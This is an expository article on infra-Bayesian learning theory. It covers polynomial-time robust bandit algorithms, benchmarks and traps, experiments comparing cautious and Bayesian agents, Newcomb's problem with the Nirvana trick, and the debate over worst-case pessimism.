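Appel and Kosoy's algorithms need few observations but may need an impractical amount of computation. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave a polynomial-time algorithm for a class of robust bandits. Its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

In this class, options and outcomes are points in two balls of any dimension, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that link the chosen option to the average outcome. Suppose a farmer chooses an amount of fertilizer and then harvests two crops that sell at different prices. A hypothesis might specify how the expected total harvest depends on the fertilizer but not how the total divides between the crops. Nature chooses the division, and in the worst case it shifts the harvest towards the cheaper crop.

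The farmer doesn't know the equations. Kosoy and Pathak's simpler algorithm starts by assuming that nature can do very little, and adds to nature's possible choices only when the results require it:

1. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of options and average outcomes it currently considers possible.
2. It chooses the option with the best worst case within the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some option, it tries that option.
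3. It repeats the option n times and averages the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

When the average falls inside the ellipsoid, the reward was about as good as the learner hoped, and the regret over the n rounds is at most about √n. When it falls outside, the regret can be of order n, and the learner enlarges the ellipsoid. Each enlargement multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so this happens only about log n times. The total regret over T rounds is about n log n + T/√n, which is of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, when n is T^(2/3).

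The learner does not have to find the equations exactly. For example, if nature always divides the harvest evenly, the farmer never learns whether other divisions are possible, but loses nothing as a result.

The faster algorithm scores an option by the lowest value of the reward plus λ times a penalty, which increases as the outcome moves away from the ellipsoid's predictions. As in Hansen and Sargent's work on economic planning, nature can depart from the current model but is penalized for it. The learner stops repeating an option as soon as the accumulated penalty reaches a fixed limit, so it does not always wait for n rounds. Regret is then about λ log T + T/λ, which is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when λ is set to √T. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then improved it to √T.

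No algorithm can do much better, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require regret of order √T. The bound gets worse when a hypothesis's equations only just touch the edge of the ball of outcomes, because a small error in the equations can then correspond to a large error about which outcomes are possible.

Small changes to the class make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, if the options form a general shape with flat faces, or if the equations also multiply the option by the outcome. A simplex is the set of all ways to assign probabilities to a fixed list of results, such as the six faces of a die, so the hard cases include ordinary problems. In all three cases, finding the best option is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a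 problem in which finding the best option is easy once the hypothesis is known but learning is still hard.

### Low benchmarks

The regret bounds compare the agent with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which may be low. Suppose the commuter's only hypothesis is B, and the train is actually on time on 85% of days and the car on 60%. The commuter takes the car every day and has no regret, because B guarantees only 0.6. Over 1,000 days, the commuter arrives late about 250 more times than someone who takes the train. If a hypothesis allows anything, the benchmark is the lowest possible reward, and any behavior has zero regret.

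Learning theorists often use the best fixed strategy in hindsight as the benchmark instead, which would lead the commuter to the train. This works when there are few strategies, but Kosoy and Pathak note that regret against this benchmark grows with the square root of the number of strategies. With 20 yes-or-no choices, there are about a million strategies, and the square root of that is about 1,000. Appel and Kosoy point to a proof that the regret can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a task.

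A better remedy within the theory is to include more precise hypotheses. Several can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret under all of them earns at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. If the commuter adds the hypothesis that the train is on time on at least 80% of days, the benchmark rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The market needs only slightly more data for each extra hypothesis, but the computation can become much harder. The guarantee therefore depends on which true hypotheses the agent has enough computing power to include.

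### Irreversible mistakes

The commuter could try the train for 25 days because a bad month did no lasting damage. Many real choices risk permanent harm. In reinforcement learning, a trap is a situation that the agent cannot leave and that permanently lowers its future reward. Gelb introduces traps together with learnability because an agent can't learn by trial and error if a single trial can put it in a trap.

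Suppose an agent has to go left or right on the first day and can never turn back. Under one hypothesis, going left brings a reward of 1 every day and going right brings nothing. Under the other, the rewards are reversed. Over T days, an agent that goes left with probability p has a regret of (1 − p)T under the first hypothesis and pT under the second. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so the agent cannot learn this pair of hypotheses however large T is, although a prior still lets it guess a direction.

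Widening the credal set does not solve this. The agent could replace the two hypotheses with a single one in which either direction may be the trap. Its regret would then be zero, but only because the new hypothesis guarantees nothing.

Robust bandits rule out traps by design. Nature can respond to past choices, but each option keeps the same credal set, so the agent can always return to an option and get at least its guaranteed value. In tasks with many steps, restarting after each episode has the same effect. If the agent acts without restarts, we must separately assume that it can recover from any mistake it might make while learning.

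## Measured costs and benefits of infra-Bayesian caution

The regret bounds limit how far an agent can fall short of a benchmark, but they don't show whether caution helps on an actual task. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published the first working infra-Bayesian learner, a small program for problems in which a choice never changes the situation. To check the program, they first gave it only ordinary probabilities in four problems with two options each. Its choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian program. They then tested it on problems where the two approaches can differ.

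### A second option that never pays less than 0.4

In the first of these experiments, each option pays 1 or nothing. The chance of a payment is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first option and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The chances can change at every step, and the agent does not know what determines them. The lowest expected payoffs are 0.3 for the first option and 0.4 for the second, so the agent takes the second option every time.

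The agent never switches from the second option to the first, even when it sees the first option's results. If the first option always gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4, the agent would keep losing an average of 0.3 per step. Aryal and colleagues defend this as the safe response, because an opponent could make the first option look attractive and then lower its probability of reward once the agent chose it.

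Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme case. An agent certain that the chance of reward is 0.7 for the first option and 0.4 for the second always takes the first. If the true chances are 0.3 and 0.8, it earns on average 0.5 less per step than it would from the second option. The infra-Bayesian agent's average shortfall is never more than 0.3 per step. But a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed chances expects 0.5 from the first option and 0.6 from the second, so it makes the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the ranges alone do not supply a prior.

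| Rule | Guaranteed payoff per step | Largest regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always the second option | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Always the first option | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The second with probability 5/8 | 0.3625 | 0.1875 |

The last row is the rule that minimizes worst-case regret when the agent ignores its results. The agent has the best guaranteed payoff but not the lowest worst-case regret, so the better "worst-case robustness" claimed in the paper's title holds for payoff but not for regret.

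The agent could also keep almost all of its guarantee while learning. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) describes a simple rule that learns any class of infra-Bayesian bandits. The agent usually takes the option with the best average reward so far, and tries the others less and less often.

Suppose nature tries to fool this agent by making the first option give a reward with probability 0.7 for 300 steps and 0.3 after that, while the second gives one with probability 0.4. Ignoring luck and the agent's occasional trials, the first option has given 210 rewards when its probability drops. Its average takes another 900 steps to fall to 0.4, and the agent then switches. By that time the agent has received 480 rewards in 1,200 steps, the same number the second option would have given, because nature can mislead the agent only by rewarding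 it well beforehand.

Algorithms for adversarial bandits, in which rewards can follow any pattern, have a similar property. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the best possible regret against the best single option as a constant times √(number of options × number of steps). For two options and 10,000 steps, the square root is about 141. If the first option always gives a reward of 0.7 and the second 0.4, the algorithm receives a total reward of 7,000 minus a modest multiple of 141, while the agent that never switches receives about 4,000. In the worst case for the second option, the algorithm still receives 4,000 minus the same multiple. Unless that small shortfall matters a great deal, the algorithm seems clearly better than never switching.

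### A rare loss of 1,000

In the second experiment, one option pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent must learn which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the better-paying option also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which option pays better but assigns no probability to the world being risky, so it guards against both possibilities. The Bayesian agents start with a fixed probability that the world is risky.

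Aryal and colleagues measured regret against someone who knows the true world. These are the results for agents that always take the option that currently looks best to them:

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
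| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The chance of the large loss follows from these figures. In a safe world, each use of the worse option adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 40 corresponds to 100 steps. In a risky world, the best policy is to take the option that yields 0.3. If the large loss has probability c, the other option has an expected reward of 0.7 − 1,000c, and each use of it adds 1,000c − 0.4 to regret. The regret of 960 is 9.6 for each of 100 steps, so c is 0.01. The share of runs with a large loss is consistent with this value, since the chance of at least one in 100 uses is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

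A median regret of 9.6 means that the agent used the dangerous option once. In the safe worlds, a regret of 39.6 means that it used the better option once and the worse one 99 times. Only the more rewarding option can be dangerous here, so the infra-Bayesian agent treats frequent rewards as a sign of danger and settles on whichever option seems to give rewards less often.

The Bayesian that expected safety has no evidence that the world is risky until its first large loss, which comes within 69 steps half the time. Its median regret corresponds to about 64 steps, roughly as expected. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and does what is best under it. With the same bad prior, this lowered the median regret only to 595.2.

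If the probability of a risky world is r, the better-paying option is worth 0.7 − 10r per step and the cautious option is worth 0.3. Leaving learning aside, a Bayesian prefers the cautious option once r is above 0.04. A Bayesian that plans to stop after the first large loss can accept a little more risk. Over 100 steps, its expected regret in a risky world is about 609, compared with 40 for needless caution in a safe one. Weighted by the probability of each world, these regrets are equal when r is about 0.06.

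The Bayesian agent that did badly was 99% sure of safety when 99% of the worlds were dangerous. Had it started with a 50% or even a 10% probability of danger, it would have been cautious from the start. The experiment shows that an agent can avoid the disaster without assigning it a probability, which is useful if nobody can supply a reasonable one. But the Bayesian agent with the right prior did exactly as well, so the experiment does not show an advantage over Bayesian agents in general.

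In the last two rows, caution just as clearly increases regret. Medians don't reflect the losses in rare risky worlds, but the Bayesian still has lower regret when those losses are included. When 1% of worlds are risky, the large losses add about 6 to the Bayesian's average regret, bringing it to roughly 7, while the infra-Bayesian agent's average is still about 39.

Kosoy developed the theory to address cases where the true environment is missing from the agent's hypotheses. Neither experiment tests such a case, because both kinds of agent had the safe and the risky worlds among their hypotheses. If the risky worlds had been missing, the infra-Bayesian agent would also have started with the dangerous option, since it guards only against possibilities its hypotheses include. Aryal and colleagues describe the program as a proof of concept limited to finitely many outcomes and small sets of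 hypotheses.

### A predictor that responds to the agent's policy

In most of the earlier games, nature's behavior did not depend on the agent's choice. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, drops this assumption. In the version that Aryal and colleagues tested, a transparent box contains $1, and an opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

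The predictor knows the probability p with which the agent one-boxes, but not how the agent's randomizing will turn out. If its accuracy is a, it predicts one-boxing with probability (2a − 1)p + (1 − a). The agent's expected payoff is therefore

10 × [(2a − 1)p + 1 − a] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10a + (20a − 11)p.

When a is above 0.55, the last term is positive and one-boxing every time is best. With an accuracy of 0.9, for example, one-boxing brings $9 on average and two-boxing brings $2. With an accuracy of 0.5, the predictor is guessing, and two-boxing is better by $1 on average. In Nozick's version, the boxes hold $1,000 and $1 million, so any accuracy above 0.5005 favours one-boxing.

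The infra-Bayesian agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by its effects, recommends two-boxing even against an excellent predictor, because the contents are already fixed and the second box always adds $1. Many learning programs would make a similar mistake because they estimate each action's value from past results. Once such a program usually one-boxes, the opaque box is usually full, so its occasional two-boxing earns $11 instead of $10. It then learns to two-box, and the predictor stops filling the box.

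The agent avoids this by comparing complete policies. But it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. Given the same information, any program that maximized expected payoff over policies would have made the same choices. The result tests how the agent represents a predictor and provides little evidence about caution.

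### The Nirvana trick

Caution does matter in the original treatment of such problems. In their 2020 sequence, Kosoy and Appel wanted to represent a perfect predictor using only environments that respond to the agent's actions. They called their method the Nirvana trick:

1. For each policy the agent might have, write down an environment in which the predictor has already predicted that policy.
2. Add the rule that the agent receives an infinite reward, "Nirvana", if it ever does something the prediction excludes.
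3. Let nature choose the environment after seeing the agent's policy. Nature wants the reward to be low, so it avoids every environment with a wrong prediction.

In the small version of Newcomb's problem, the trick reverses the cautious choice:

| Choice | If the prediction is one-boxing | If the prediction is two-boxing | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, without the trick | 10 | 0 | 0 |
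| Two-box, without the trick | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| One-box, with the trick | 10 | infinite | 10 |
| Two-box, with the trick | infinite | 1 | 1 |

The trick gives the agent an infinite reward if nature's prediction is wrong, so nature won't leave the opaque box empty for an agent that always one-boxes. Without the trick, nature could empty the box even for that agent, so the agent would take both boxes to be sure of $1.

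The infinite reward is a problem if the agent randomizes, because an agent that tosses a coin contradicts either prediction half the time, so its expected reward is infinite whatever nature does. Kosoy and Appel therefore allowed only deterministic policies. They also considered a milder version in which a wrong prediction gives the agent the highest ordinary reward in every later round. This version fits better with learning theory but covers fewer problems.

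*A very non technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*, by Matolcsi, explains how an agent could learn to one-box without starting from a description of the predictor. The agent includes a hypothesis that a wrong prediction wipes out all its losses, which is the Nirvana rule stated in terms of losses. It occasionally one-boxes to see what happens. If the contents of the box are unrelated to its choices, it soon returns to taking both boxes. If one-boxing keeps coinciding with a full box, the hypothesis with the predictor explains the results best. Matolcsi finds the rule "kind of hacky", though less so in the more general mathematics of scales and offsets. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* works through repeated versions of the problem in which the box is opaque or transparent, or the predictor makes occasional errors.

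### The dispute over pessimism

Readers of the 2020 sequence soon questioned the worst-case rule. One pointed out that the worst case can be arbitrarily far from the average one. In the worst case, a person has a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody chooses plans by how well they would work if that happened. This objection resembles Harsanyi's complaint about the traveller who will not fly.

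Kosoy replied that the agent also has a prior over hypotheses, one of which can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke. The agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly, so it assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

Another exchange, about a meteor that might strike at any moment, shows how much the prior matters. Suppose a day's work is worth 10 if no meteor comes and 0 if one does, and a day of saying goodbye to friends is worth 2 without a meteor and 1 with one. An agent that gives the meteor a prior weight of 5% values work at 9.5 and goodbyes at 1.95, so it works. An agent that has no prior over whether the meteor comes compares the worst cases, 0 for work and 1 for goodbyes, and says goodbye every day. If the meteor made every plan worthless, it would not affect the first agent's choice, because the meteor hypothesis would add the same amount to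 every plan's expected value.

The agent in the first experiment has only one hypothesis, which allows any chances within the ranges. Suppose it also considers a second hypothesis, that the first option always pays with a probability of at least 0.6, and expects to make 10,000 choices. It could start with the first option and switch permanently to the second if its total payments ever fell 10 below an average of 0.4 per step. Under the original hypothesis, this plan loses at most about 10 payments compared with always taking the second option. Under the new one, it raises the guaranteed total by nearly 2,000. A prior weight of just over half a percent on the new hypothesis is enough to make the agent try the first option.

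Kosoy's reply works well here. The agent failed to learn because of the single hypothesis it was using. Adding another hypothesis with a tiny weight lets it learn while keeping its protection against an environment that changes without warning.

The reply is less satisfying for the rare loss of 1,000. The natural remedy, treating "safe" and "risky" as two hypotheses with prior weights, makes the agent an ordinary Bayesian because neither hypothesis leaves nature anything to choose. The agent is no longer too cautious in safe worlds, but it again depends on a probability of risk, which Aryal and colleagues wanted to avoid.

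This probability matters less in a longer run. The agent can use the higher-reward option until the first large loss, then stop. In a risky world, that loss comes after 100 steps on average and leaves the agent about 960 worse off, however much longer the run lasts. In a safe world, the agent gains 0.4 per step without limit. An agent that considers the two worlds equally likely should therefore try the option if it expects the run to last more than about 2,400 steps. If it gives the safe world a 10% probability, the threshold rises to about 21,600 steps. With only 100 steps, it must be at least 94% sure that the world is safe.

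This works only because the agent can continue after losing 1,000. A fatal loss would be a trap, and the agent's caution would then depend entirely on what it believed beforehand. The stroke in the original objection is such a trap. A person learns from other people's lives that strokes are rare, and an agent would need similar evidence before Kosoy's hypothesis could make it less cautious.

An agent could instead average over each set of distributions. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that averaging leads back to the Bayesian setting and its limited guarantees. Suppose someone offers the agent in the first experiment a sure 0.45 per step. A Bayesian with a uniform prior refuses because it expects 0.6 from the second option, but it could get only 0.4. The cautious agent accepts and never gets less than 0.45, but it gives up as much as 0.35 per step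 if the second option is at its best. Averaging is better if the prior is roughly right, and the disagreement is about how often it will be.

An agent doesn't need to assume the worst case to solve Newcomb's problem. A forum commenter noticed that an agent that assumes the best case would also one-box if wrong predictions brought an infinite penalty. Kosoy assumes the worst case because it gives a lower bound on how well the agent does, and best-case reasoning gives no comparable guarantee.

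Matolcsi objects that this lower bound can be too weak to prevent obvious mistakes. For example, an agent may have learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. If enough good things happen that none of its hypotheses explain, its reward exceeds the guarantee, and it could touch the stove again without violating the regret bound. The same problem arises in the first experiment. If the second option actually yields 0.8 and the first 0.3, an agent that splits its choices evenly averages 0.55. That is above the guaranteed 0.4, so the agent has no regret by the infra-Bayesian standard, even though it picks the worse option half the time.

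Matolcsi's introduction gives a similar example with a sequence of digits. The digit is 0 at positions divisible by a square number above 1, and 1 elsewhere, so every fourth digit is 0. An agent that knows only that every fourth digit is 0, and faces an opponent that can foresee its guesses, can guarantee being right a quarter of the time. Always guessing 1 easily meets that guarantee on the actual sequence, where it is right about 61% of the time, even though it gets every fourth digit wrong.

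Kosoy answers that overall success matters more than particular guesses, and that a wrong guess might make other digits easier to predict. As for the stove, a sensible learning algorithm would touch it only if some plausible hypothesis made that worth trying. This is probably true of the algorithms people would build, and the program in the experiments would not waste its choices this way. But the good behaviour comes from the algorithm, and the regret bound does not guarantee it. Kosoy looked for a stronger requirement that would rule out touching the stove and found problems with the first proposals.
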